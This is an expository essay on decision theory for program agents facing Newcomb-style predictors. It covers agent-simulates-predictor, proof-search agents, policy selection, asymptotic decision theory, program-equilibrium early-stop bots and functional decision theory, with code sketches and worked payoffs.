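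McAllister's function M can hide this gap but can't fill it, because M could include either assumption about S, that it would reach the answer "one-box" quickly or that it would do so slowly.

John Wentworth discusses a related omission in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*. When we describe running code as an agent, we keep its input-output behaviour and discard how it calculates. Wentworth considers an abstraction valid if the discarded details of separate parts are independent once we know the high-level description. Astronomers can treat distant stars as point masses because the details of the plasma in one give no further information about the plasma in another. But two instances of the same source code share all their low-level structure, so describing just one as an agent discards details that also give information about the other. Wentworth suggests drawing the agent's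 boundary around both instances.

He admits that he can't yet say why this matters, since the outcome in his example depends only on what the instances do, not how they do it. It matters directly in `less_time` and `less_detail`, where the payoff depends on the number of steps or the wording of the code.

One repair, following Slepnev, is to add the missing property to the table, so that a policy specifies a running time along with each output. This works for time because S can stop early or stall while it is running. It works less well for types. Dai originally asked what S should be, and a programmer who hasn't written S yet could choose its comments, structure and speed. But an S that is already running can't change a comment that the predictor has read. It can treat its type as under its control only to the extent that a different choice would have required different code.

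### Whether such problems are fair

One objection to `less_time` and `less_detail` is that they reward particular algorithms instead of good decisions. If a world program can inspect anything about the agent's code, then for any decision theory, however ridiculous, someone can write a problem that only that theory solves. For example, a program might pay a dollar to agents whose source code, read as a number, is prime. An agent that doesn't get the dollar hasn't necessarily reasoned poorly. On this view, the world program should receive only the agent's table of inputs and outputs.

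Yudkowsky calls problems that meet a standard like this "decision-determined". Such a problem may not refer to any property of the agent except what it decides in the situations it faces. Random error is allowed, so `flip` qualifies. `less_time` does not, because it refers to the number of steps. Nozick's rule of leaving the box empty for players who randomise does not qualify either.

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post about timeless decision theory, gives a clear example of an unfair problem, called Discrimination. Omega leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the agent uses timeless decision theory, and puts in $1,000,000 otherwise. This is `less_detail` with a hostile table entry. An agent that uses the theory cannot get the million, so it should take both boxes and leave with $1,000.

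If we accepted the objection, we would admit only problems in which the payoff depends on the table alone. That would exclude most of the predictors an agent could meet, because no real predictor can run an agent forever, reproduce its surroundings completely or record every detail of how it works. An agent also can't refuse to be in a world whose program breaks a rule about what programs may inspect.

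The predictor in `less_time` also doesn't single out any theory for punishment. It rewards any agent that one-boxes in time, including a very simple one, and an agent that loses the million by thinking too long could have won it by deciding sooner. The agent targeted in Discrimination has no such remedy. The case for calling a deadline unfair is therefore much weaker than the case against a predictor that sorts agents by a label they can't change.

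Some agents are still at a disadvantage when the payoff depends only on the agent's choice. In a problem that the same post counts as fair, Omega simulates an agent that uses timeless decision theory and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxes. Omega then offers the boxes to whoever is playing. A player who uses timeless decision theory will reason as in the ordinary Newcomb problem, one-box and get $1,000,000. A player who uses a different theory, and whose choice has no bearing on the simulated agent's, can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Omega never looks at the player's code, and anyone who makes the same choice gets the same payoff, but players who resemble the simulated agent still earn less.

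## A weaker predictor that the agent can itself run

A predictor that lacks the computing power to run S at all, even up to a deadline, can still read S's code and reason about it in general terms, as a programmer can often see what a program will return without executing it. If S has far more computing power, enough to run the predictor from start to finish, the extra power can cost S the million, even though it should help S or at least do no harm.

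Gary Drescher came up with this problem, known as "agent simulates predictor". Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, listed it among the open problems of decision theory in the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010). In May 2011 he wrote a separate post about it, *Example decision theory problem*.

### How S loses the million

In the world program, a function that never runs S replaces the exact call:

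```
def weaker():
    prediction = reason_about(source_code(S))
    return payoff(prediction, S("two boxes"))
```

`reason_about` looks for a short argument about what S must return, and forecasts two-boxing if it finds none. Here is an S with the power to run it:

```
def S(x):
    prediction = reason_about(source_code(S))
    if payoff(prediction, "two-box") > payoff(prediction, "one-box"):
        return "two-box"
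    return "one-box"
```

S first runs `reason_about` on its own code, as the world program does, and gets the same forecast. With the forecast fixed, two-boxing pays $1,000 more either way, so S two-boxes. The predictor can work this out without executing anything, because the code plainly computes the forecast, holds it fixed and picks the larger payoff. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and S collects $1,000, whereas a one-line program that returns "one-box" would have collected $1,000,000.

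In 2023, Wei Dai returned to the 2010 thread and attributed the problem to his theory being updateless about observations but not about logical facts. Running the predictor doesn't change S's input or the weights on the world programs. But S then knows what one line of the world program returns, and it assigns that result probability 1 for every output it considers. Dai still regarded the problem as open.

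For this S, q1 and q2 are equal (both 1 or both 0), so the response gap is zero. A programmer deciding what code to give S would see a gap of 1, because the predictor makes a favourable forecast for an obvious one-boxer but not for an obvious two-boxer. This predictor's response rates depend on how much S has already calculated when it estimates them.

Adding a random error doesn't help. Suppose the predictor reverses the result of `reason_about` one time in ten, and S can compute the result but not the error. After a favourable result, two-boxing is worth $901,000 and one-boxing $900,000. After an unfavourable result, two-boxing is worth $101,000 and one-boxing $100,000. So S two-boxes in both cases and averages $101,000, while the one-line program averages $900,000.

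Without injected noise, a weak reasoner makes errors on particular programs. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between programs at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an example from an early tournament of programs that could read each other's code. Many entries only checked whether the opponent's code contained certain words, and as he remembered it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway. Filan took part in a later tournament that disqualified slow programs, and he found that such simple checks were still better than nothing.

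S can also make the predictor wrong on purpose by running `reason_about` and doing the opposite, just as an agent facing transparent boxes can defy the forecast it sees. So the predictor can have a 90 percent record only in a population where few programs do this. S doesn't profit from doing it here, because if `reason_about` gives up and uses its default, S one-boxes and finds nothing.

### Stopping early

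A commenter in the 2010 thread asked why S couldn't choose not to predict the predictor. Slepnev replied that the challenge was to find a general theory that handles this case automatically, and that existing versions of updateless decision theory had "no concept of 'stop thinking'".

The commenter also asked why S wouldn't one-box even after computing the forecast, as an updateless agent can when it sees a full transparent box. Slepnev replied that the versions of the agent that search for proofs would find no proof that one-boxing leads to a favourable forecast, because they don't "know" during the search that they will use only a small fraction of their computing resources.

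This is the converse of the limited predictor problem, where S loses by missing a deadline. Here S could reach the answer "one-box" immediately, but it loses because it then learns something that makes that answer look wrong.

### Two proof searchers

In a formal version, the agent and the predictor both search for proofs, using two sets of axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) describes the whole numbers. ZFC, the set theory mathematicians usually take as their foundation, is stronger. It can prove that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about the whole numbers is true. PA can't prove this about itself, and it can't even prove that ZFC is consistent.

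Like Slepnev's agent in the limited predictor problem, the agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It looks first for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, and two-boxes if it finds no proof. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing.

In the first case, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to some length N, and the predictor searches all PA proofs, however long. The agent can't carry out the predictor's search, but it can prove that the search will give the right answer:

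- If PA proves that the agent one-boxes, then the agent does one-box, because ZFC knows that PA is sound.
- If the agent one-boxes, it does so after a limited number of steps, so PA can prove it by writing out every step.

ZFC therefore proves that the box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes. This proof has to mention N but not go through N steps, so its length grows roughly as log N and falls within the agent's limit when N is large. The agent concludes that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that another action leads to more, so it one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box.

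The second case swaps the two searches. Now the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches all PA proofs. Because the predictor's search is finite, the agent can run it to the end and prove in PA what the forecast is. If the box is full, PA proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, so the agent two-boxes. If the box is empty, the best result PA proves is that two-boxing leads to $1,000, so the agent two-boxes again. ZFC proves that PA's theorems are true, so it can prove that the agent two-boxes in either case. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

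The swap changes both the axioms and the computing power, but the computing power explains why the agents choose differently. Even if PA gives the second agent no reason to trust a predictor that uses ZFC, that doesn't explain its choice, because with ZFC it would still compute the forecast first and then two-box. (The predictor might no longer be able to prove what the agent does, in which case it leaves the box empty by default.) The first agent one-boxes because all it knows about the forecast is that it matches the agent's own choice. The second agent knows the forecast itself, so the match no longer affects its decision. The stronger axioms let the weaker side reach correct conclusions about a computation it can't run.

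A halting oracle solved the problem that the deadline predictor posed for Slepnev's agent, so a stronger oracle might help here. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, a write-up of an idea by Jessica Taylor, replaces the limits on proof length with two oracles. One side has an ordinary halting oracle and uses ZFC. The other has a second-level oracle, which can determine whether a program halts even if that program consults a halting oracle. This second side uses PA plus every true statement of the form "all whole numbers pass this check", where a program can perform the check on any single number.

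The results are the same as before. The agent one-boxes if the predictor has the second-level oracle. An agent that has the oracle itself is more powerful, but it two-boxes and gets $1,000. The oracles make the proofs cleaner, but nobody can build machines that have them.

### A rock, a reasoner and the question of fairness

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the 2010 thread, objected that the predictor is in effect "a rock". He argued that its output doesn't depend on the agent's decision, and that the agent loses only because the problem's description implicitly stipulates a rock that says "two-box". Drescher accepted that the forecast doesn't depend on the decision as the theory defines "depend". But he was asking whether that definition is the right one for making decisions, which the theory itself couldn't settle.

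Dai later replied that the predictor is reasoning about the agent, and `weaker` supports this. If we replace S with the one-line program, the forecast changes, which wouldn't happen with a rock. Nesov's objection does apply to an S that has finished running `reason_about`, since nothing S returns at that point will change the forecast. Nesov came to prefer a version in which the agent can simulate the predictor but doesn't have to, or doesn't have to use the result. This seems the better way to state the problem, because the loss then results from something S does.

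Chris Leong raised a different complaint in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*. He was inclined to accept Newcomb's problem as decision-determined and therefore fair. But he pointed out that the weak predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor can predict only agents with simple enough algorithms, so the agent's algorithm matters as well as its decision.

The replies disagreed. One respondent had defined three classes of fair problem: single-player games drawn as decision trees, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. The three classes turned out to be basically equivalent, and this problem fits none of them. The respondent had found no satisfactory class of ordinary programs, and agreed that the problem seemed unfair in spirit.

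Another respondent imagined a long series of rounds in which both sides know what happened in all the earlier ones. A predictor that learns from experience will eventually predict any agent that follows a consistent policy, whatever its source code. Only the policy then affects the payoff, so the problem looks fair. This argument is convincing for the series but doesn't apply to a single round, where `reason_about` might fail to analyze an S that runs the predictor, ignores the result and one-boxes, although it easily analyzes the one-line program. Two agents that make the same choice would then receive different amounts.

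A third respondent would call any problem fair if it captures something about the real world, and traced this one to bargaining. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A human plays against an updateless agent that can simulate the human completely. The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever number they write, so they write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. The human gets $8 more than the agent despite being unable to simulate it.

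Oesterheld told Filan that he thought even a standard based only on the agent's behaviour wasn't enough to make a problem fair.

### Choosing a policy before learning too much

If S loses because it knows the forecast when it decides, it could decide earlier. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes a way to do this with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market, and its probabilities become more reliable the longer it runs.

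Demski's agent first runs the inductor to stage f(n), which is much earlier than stage n and might be the logarithm of n. Using only the rough beliefs it has at that stage, it picks the policy with the highest expected payoff. A policy is a program that takes the stage-n beliefs as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor to stage n and takes the action the policy returns.

The predictor runs its own inductor to an intermediate stage, g(n). The predictor is too weak to reproduce everything the agent will eventually know, but it can reproduce the agent's choice of policy if the agent makes that choice at a stage f(n) that is small enough compared with g(n). At stage f(n), the agent hasn't worked out the forecast and can still treat it as something that responds to the policy, so it chooses to one-box predictably. The agent later learns the forecast, but the policy doesn't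 use that information.

The agent's best policy depends on how the predictor uses its probabilities. Demski considers a predictor that fills the box if it assigns at least a 95 percent probability to one-boxing. The agent then does best by one-boxing just over 95 percent of the time, which earns an average of almost $1,000,050 with the usual prizes. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the probability it assigns to one-boxing, the agent should always one-box.

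Demski called the method a "dirty trick". The agent must choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the forecast, and he had no principled way to find that moment. His results concern the limit as n grows. For an actual agent with n equal to one million, the natural logarithm gives stage 14, when the inductor's probabilities would be practically worthless.

Richard Ngo suggested adding an earlier stage at which the agent decides how to use the beliefs at stage f(n). Martín Soto answered that extra stages protect better against learning too much, but also lead to more foolish decisions by the earliest stage, which knows the least. He thinks there is no general solution, because an agent can't know which information to ignore unless it has already thought about it or happened to start with the right beliefs.

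The chosen policy is also locked in, and the method appears to get at least one problem wrong. In Troll Bridge, an agent receives 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 5 for staying put and 0 if a troll blows up the bridge. Demski's agent occasionally experiments at random to learn about its options, and the troll blows up the bridge only when a crossing is one of these experiments. A deliberate crossing would be safe. Demski sketched a proof that the agent nonetheless concludes that crossing leads to 0, and argued that this eventually happens for any f that keeps growing. In the comments, Paul Christiano wasn't persuaded by the proof.

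Demski later raised a deeper doubt about cases where the other side does more than predict. An agent that chooses its policy early is trying to move first, so that everyone else has to respond to its commitment. This does no harm against a predictor that only forecasts. But two such agents facing each other would both hurry to commit before learning what the other will do, which he described as a race to make the most uninformed decision. He still favoured the updateless approach of ignoring observations, but doubted that it works for facts an agent learns by thinking.

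### Plugging other agents into the problem

Asymptotic decision theory reaches one-boxing without an early commitment. It represents a possible decision problem as an "embedder", a function that takes an agent as input and returns what happens to that agent. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, which dates from 2018, the method starts with a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies, and each round has three steps:

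1. It inserts itself into every embedder and discards those whose expected result differs from what really happens.
2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates the payoff from the best strategy on its list.
3. It picks the embedder that offers the highest payoff and follows the strategy that is best there.

The correct embedder for `weaker` inserts the same strategy into both the forecast and the choice. "Always one-box" then returns $1,000,000 and "always two-box" returns $1,000, so the agent learns to one-box.

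A more ordinary agent based on a logical inductor estimates the payoff of each action and sometimes tries an action at random to check its estimates. The weak predictor can't foresee these rare experiments, so on those rounds the contents of the box don't depend on the action, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more. The agent learns to two-box more often, until it two-boxes every round and receives only $1,000 each time.

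The new method's optimism is disastrous when the list of embedders is infinite. For example, if pressing a button always gives an electric shock, and the list includes "one shock, then rewards forever", "two shocks, then rewards forever" and so on, the agent keeps pressing because some embedder always predicts that the next press will be better. The method also treats each choice separately and doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging. There is no proof that it performs as well as it should, even when every embedder on the list is well behaved. The 2018 account adds that one of the main theorems in the original paper is false.

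*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* argued that the method also fails in chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In one embedder, the opponent sees the agent's strategy and responds to it, so going straight seems to make the opponent swerve. Two agents that use this embedder both go straight and crash. One suggested explanation, which the post later questioned, was that the method assumes the agent will get whatever another agent would get by following the same strategy. That assumption also makes the agent one-box, so repairing the method might bring back two-boxing.

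The 2018 account rejects the argument about chicken. After enough crashes, the agent discards the embedder that predicted a swerving opponent, because it doesn't match what happens. Under the remaining embedders, the agent should swerve. This reply seems right about the long run, but the agents have to crash before they learn to swerve.

### When each side runs the other

The weak predictor reasons about S because it can't run S. If it had enough power and did run S, an S that runs the predictor first would cause a different failure:

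```
def predictor():
    return S("two boxes")

def S(x):
    return predictor()
```

Each call starts the other and waits for an answer that never comes, so the world program never reaches a payoff.

The same loop occurs in program games, in which players submit programs that read each other's source code and then choose on the players' behalf. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Oesterheld described to Filan, each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. The earliest programs to achieve cooperation cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so one extra space in the code would prevent it. Running the opponent's program to see what it does is more robust, but if both programs do this, neither finishes.

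Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop with a random early stop:

```
def fair_bot(opponent):
    if chance(epsilon):
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(fair_bot)
```

When this program meets a copy of itself, the first copy usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again. Each run has probability epsilon of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. Each earlier run then copies the answer of the run it started, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round of a repeated game and then copying the opponent's previous move.

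A smaller epsilon makes the program harder to exploit but slower. At epsilon = 0.1, an opponent that always defects gets the $3 one time in ten. Including the $1 it takes for itself, it averages $1.30, while an opponent that cooperates gets $3. The chain averages 10 runs, and about one chain in 200 goes past 50. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists the potentially long run times among the program's weaknesses.

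The same device works for Newcomb's problem:

```
def early_stop():
    if chance(0.1):
        return "one-box"
    return S("two boxes")

def mutual():
    return payoff(early_stop(), S("two boxes"))
```

S can now call `early_stop()` once before it chooses, and the program will still finish with probability 1. The earlier noisy predictors would have been perfect without their random element, but this program needs one to run at all.

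An S that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000, and an S that always two-boxes averages $101,000, so q1 is 1, q2 is 0.1 and the gap is 0.9. An S that runs `early_stop` and copies the answer also gets $1,000,000, because every chain ends in "one-box". If the early stop returned "two-box" instead, every chain would end that way, and the same S would get $1,000. For this S, the early stop's answer determines the outcome every time, even if the early stop comes up only one time in ten.

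The early stop doesn't solve the agent-simulates-predictor problem. An S that runs `early_stop`, treats the answer as the forecast, and picks the larger payoff still two-boxes and averages $101,000. But S no longer learns the actual forecast, because its own run of `early_stop` uses fresh random numbers. An S that does the opposite of whatever it sees could make `reason_about` wrong every time, but it makes this predictor wrong just over half the time.

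A chance of stopping early may not be enough to make the process finish if each run can start several others. Suppose the predictor stops early with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs S three times and takes the majority answer, while S runs the predictor once. Each run of the predictor then leads to 2.7 more on average, and the whole process finishes only about 10 percent of the time. To guarantee that it finishes, the predictor would have to stop early with probability at least two thirds.

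Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) discuss the same difficulty for three-player games in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A program that runs both opponents starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, where ε is the chance of an early stop, and they call the result "a hydra of simulations". In their remedy, each program draws a random depth before it runs anything, then passes on the random numbers so that every program it runs gets a smaller depth. Programs at depth zero answer at once. If all the programs follow this rule, the calls can't go deeper than the first draw, but the method needs control over the random numbers that the simulated programs receive.

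Programs can also cooperate when only one of them simulates the other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) pairs the random-stop program with one that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. The two programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. This closely resembles agent simulates predictor, since the random-stop program runs its opponent, which reasons about it through proofs. The random-stop program does well because it copies the result of its simulation, whereas S used the result to look for another $1,000.

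## A separate program whose output is correlated with the agent's

Most of the predictors so far have started from S, by running it, running part of it or reading its code. A predictor can also be a separate program, Q, that never calls S and never examines it, yet tends to return the same answer:

```
def separate():
    return payoff(Q(), S("two boxes"))
```

Nothing in this code connects the forecast to the choice. If the two match 90 percent of the time, that may be because Q reasons the way S does, or because Q bases its forecast on where the agent grew up. S has to work out the response rates from what it knows about both programs, and decision theorists disagree about how to do this.

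### From an equivalent program to a nationality

The dependence is strongest when Q is provably equivalent to S. Suppose `agent1` makes the forecast and `agent2` moves the agent's hand, while S knows its own code under a third name, `agent3`:

```
def world():
    return payoff(agent1(), agent2())
```

S appears nowhere in this program, not even in the choice. But if S can prove that `agent1` and `agent2` always return what `agent3` returns, it can reason as if the program called S twice. The response rates are therefore the same as for an exact call, with q1 = 1 and q2 = 0.

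Two programs can compute the same function in such different ways that S never proves them equivalent. Suppose S assigns probability c to `agent1` being equivalent and otherwise treats it as unrelated. The response gap is then c, and S should one-box if c is above 0.001.

Now suppose that the two programs share only a subroutine:

```
def S(x):
    return final_check(compare(x))

def Q():
    return hunch() or compare("two boxes")
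```

`compare` works out which choice has the higher expected payoff, and `final_check` nearly always passes the answer on unchanged. Q uses `compare` only if `hunch` returns nothing. S can't run `hunch`, but assigns probability 0.8 to it returning nothing and 0.1 to each answer.

If `compare` had given the other answer, Q's forecast would usually have changed too, which makes q1 0.9 and q2 0.1. But S's output could also have been different because `final_check` overruled `compare`, and then Q's forecast would have stayed the same. If S gives weight v to the first possibility, the gap between q1 and q2 is 0.8v, but the code doesn't determine v.

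Agreement on most inputs can be even less informative. Suppose Q matches S on 900 inputs out of 1,000. Q might apply S's rule to those 900 and reverse it on the rest. If S can't tell whether "two boxes" is one of the 900, q1 is 0.9 and q2 is 0.1. But Q might also return "one-box" every time and match S only because S one-boxes on 900 inputs, in which case the gap between q1 and q2 is zero.

Finally, Q might use only the agent's score on a childhood test, or the agent's nationality, without reasoning about boxes at all. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the nationality example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), where Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Suppose half the players are Scottish and half are English, and 90 percent of the Scots and 10 percent of the English one-box. If Q predicts one-boxing for every Scot and two-boxing for every English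 player, it is correct for 90 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers.

A Scot would still be a Scot if S returned "two-box", so the gap is zero. The childhood test is harder to judge because the answer depends on what it measured. If it measured running speed, the gap is zero, as with nationality. But if it asked the child to think through Newcomb's problem, and the adult still thinks about it in the same way, the score came from something like a shared subroutine.

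### Conditioning on the output, or holding Q fixed

One general rule for finding q1 and q2 is to condition on S's output, treating it as evidence about Q. An agent that doesn't know its own nationality would then set q1 to 0.9 and q2 to 0.1 and take one box. The opposite rule is a logical counterfactual that changes S's output and holds Q fixed. Half the players are Scots, so under this rule q1 and q2 are both 0.5. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so the agent takes both boxes.

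Holding Q fixed works badly for `agent1`. It requires S to suppose that two provably equivalent programs return different answers, and an S that reasons this way two-boxes and collects $1,000.

Conditioning has its own problems. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates one with a choice between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her. Her expected payoff conditional on taking the $100 is therefore about −$900, so she takes the $1, which makes her belief correct. An agent that is certain of its choice can't condition on the alternative at all, because the alternative has probability zero.

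### How functional decision theory supposes a different output

Functional decision theory tries to keep the connection to `agent1` and drop the connection to nationality. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) explains that agents following this theory consider which output of their decision function, rather than which physical action, would lead to the best outcome. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) compares theories by how much of the world they change to fit the supposed choice. Evidential decision theory changes a great deal, causal decision theory changes as little as possible, and functional decision theory falls in between.

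A different output from the decision function would change whatever "subjunctively depends" on that function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it. If two working calculators add 6288 and 1048 and one displays 7336, the other will too, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe. Their colours can match without this dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

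To apply the idea, the agent needs a probability distribution P and a graph G whose arrows show what depends on what. One variable in the graph stands for the output of the agent's own decision function, given P, G and an observation x. The agent sets this variable to "one-box", recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest alone. It then does the same for "two-box" and compares the expected payoffs, V:

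FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

The `do` operation comes from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Causal decision theory applies it to the physical act, which has no arrow to the prediction. Here it is applied to the decision function, which has arrows to both the act and the prediction. With a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

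In this graph, a separate variable makes the prediction accurate with probability 0.99, whatever the agent decides. This is the program `flip` with a 1 percent error rate. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when the predictor's model is imperfect, the interdependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". Their worked example models the weakening by adding noise to an exact dependence, so it doesn't show how to treat a Q that shares only part of S.

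The graph for the smoking lesion has no arrow from the decision function to cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares make smoking worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer worth $1,000,000. Simple conditioning would again give $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. The functional decision theorist smokes, because the risk of cancer is the same whether she supposes that her decision function outputs smoking or refraining.

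| What Q does | Gap from conditioning | Gap with Q held fixed | Gap in functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the same function as S | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Usually relies on `compare`, as S does | about 0.8 | 0 | 0.8v |
| Applies S's rule to 90 percent of inputs and reverses it on the rest | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reads a childhood test | 0.8 | 0 | 0 or more, depending on the test |
| Reads the agent's nationality | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

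The last column relies on a graph whose arrows somebody has to draw. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any logical sentence and updates the whole model as if it were true, but they don't know how to define one, so they require the graph as an input. Pearl showed how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They regard it as technical, since mathematicians already reason about conjectures that may be false, and people can often tell when somebody is predicting them.

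They do offer an argument for separating the predictor from the lesion. Suppose a causal decision theorist could bind herself to one-box before the predictor acts, and bind herself not to smoke before the cancer spreads. She would make only the first promise, because only that one improves her prospects. By the same test, nationality belongs with the lesion, since promising to one-box doesn't make an English player Scottish. But the test can't be the general rule, because it would wrongly put `agent1` with the lesion if `agent1` runs on the other side of the universe, where a promise that binds only S has no effect on it.

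### Supposing something impossible

If S in fact returns "one-box", that output is logically necessary, so when the agent considers two-boxing, it supposes something mathematically false. Schwarz knows of no good model for such suppositions and gives three reasons for concern in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

The first problem comes from proof by contradiction. Mathematicians who suppose something false accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if S had returned "two-box", the opaque box would have been empty and would also have held a million dollars. The second problem concerns probability. An agent that supposes that S returned "two-box" presumably remains certain of the basic facts of arithmetic, some of which entail that the supposition is false. Its revised beliefs then break the laws of probability, which require an agent that is certain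 of something to be certain of whatever it entails.

The third is about how far the change spreads. A supposition about a mathematical function isn't limited to one time and place. If the theory had recommended a different act in this problem, could the agent still assume that its recommendations in other problems would be unchanged? If not, the agent might choose an act here because of what a related act would achieve in another problem.

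Schwarz's example is a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he values existing even if he is miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man might never have been born, so the theory recommends having them.

The father's decision is a separate program, and the example works only if father and son computed the same function. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, the variable to change is FDT(P, G, x), which includes the agent's beliefs and values. If the father's beliefs and values were identical to the son's, one variable represents both decisions. If he cared about slightly different things, the graph has two variables, and the theory has no rule for whether a change in one should affect the other. This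 is the shared subroutine problem again, and it is more damaging than the first two problems because somebody could solve those and still not know how large v is.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered avoiding impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if the agent used some other decision function. They concluded that this doesn't help, because the predictor has studied the function the agent really uses. The agent would still have to suppose that this function's behaviour had changed to match the other function's, and that the forecast had changed with it.

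### Neal's argument from categories

Neal recommends two-boxing against a predictor that uses categories such as nationality, and argues that somebody could build such a predictor. The philosopher Arif Ahmed had described Newcomb's problem as a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. Neal replies that groups differ on average in almost everything, including how well they play backgammon, so they surely also differ in how often they one-box.

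Place of birth, height, brain volume and whether someone has taken a philosophy course give 16 categories if each has two values. Twenty such facts would give more than a million, too many for the predictor to sample each one, but a statistical model could estimate the rates. There is a little evidence that this could work. After their experiment with the imaginary computer program, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule, based on participants' earlier answers, that would have correctly classified 70 percent of one-boxers and 71 percent of two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably be less accurate on others. Still, a predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance for evidential and causal decision theory to disagree.

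If a player knows both the predictor's rule and their own category, even conditioning on the choice gives a gap of zero, because the choice adds no information. The dispute is about players who don't know at least one of these.

Neal starts from the smoking lesion problem, where almost everyone agrees that smoking is right. Evidential decision theorists often defend smoking by pointing to the desire to smoke, which they call a tickle. The lesion leads to smoking by causing this desire, so a smoker who notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion, and lighting a cigarette adds no further evidence.

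He then changes the story so that this defence isn't available. Everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless. The lesion affects which decision rule people follow, so those who have it tend to reason their way to smoking. There is no tickle to notice, and the decision to smoke is itself evidence of the lesion. Neal thinks that smoking is still right, because abstaining doesn't remove the lesion. Ahmed had dismissed lesions of this kind as absurd, arguing that a lesion that causes smoking would do so even in people who had never heard of the correlation. Neal answers that we can just as easily imagine a world in which everyone has heard of it.

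The next step is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor makes one forecast for the whole population, based on what the majority of a sample did. Suppose players know that either 90 percent or 10 percent of the population one-boxes, and they consider the two equally likely. A player who one-boxes and thinks of herself as typical should then believe that one-boxers are the majority with probability

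(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Conditioning therefore gives q1 = 0.9 and q2 = 0.1, the same response rates as `flip`. But every player faces an identical opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

Prediction by category applies the same method to each group separately. A player may not know what links her choice to other people's, which could be her genes or a book that many of them have read. According to Neal, she doesn't need to know, because two-boxing would be better whatever the link. He suspects that people one-box in these cases because the possible causes are too numerous to picture, whereas the lesion is either present or absent.

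### Better average returns

The evidential reply is that one-boxers get richer. Ahmed and Huw Price, whom Neal quotes, argue that the act evidential decision theory recommends in such problems has the better average return. This is true of the Scots and the English taken together:

| Players | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Scots | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| English | $0 | $1,000 |
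| Everyone | $900,000 | $101,000 |

Two-boxers average $1,000 more than one-boxers within each nation but $799,000 less overall, because most one-boxers are Scots and the predictor fills the box for Scots. S shouldn't compare the overall averages, because an agent can't change its nation by choosing an output. In the impersonal problem, even the overall average favours two-boxers, although conditioning still recommends one-boxing.

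The philosopher John Pollock imagined a predictor that relies on a gene, and a $500 test that tells the player which variant she has. He argued that since she should take both boxes whatever the result, she should take both without paying for the test. Ahmed objects that choosing before the test and choosing after it are different problems, because her choice is evidence of what the box contains only before the test. Different acts can therefore be rational at the two times.

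That position is consistent but expensive. Suppose the two variants are equally common, the gene predicts choices with 90 percent accuracy, and asking for the test is not evidence of either variant. An evidential agent expects $900,000 if it one-boxes untested, and $501,000 if it takes the test for free and then two-boxes. So it would pay up to $399,000 to avoid the test. Neal says that in the smoking version such an agent would pay to learn whether it had the lesion, but on these assumptions it would pay not to learn. An updateless S two-boxes whatever the test shows, so it has no reason to pay either for the information or to avoid it.

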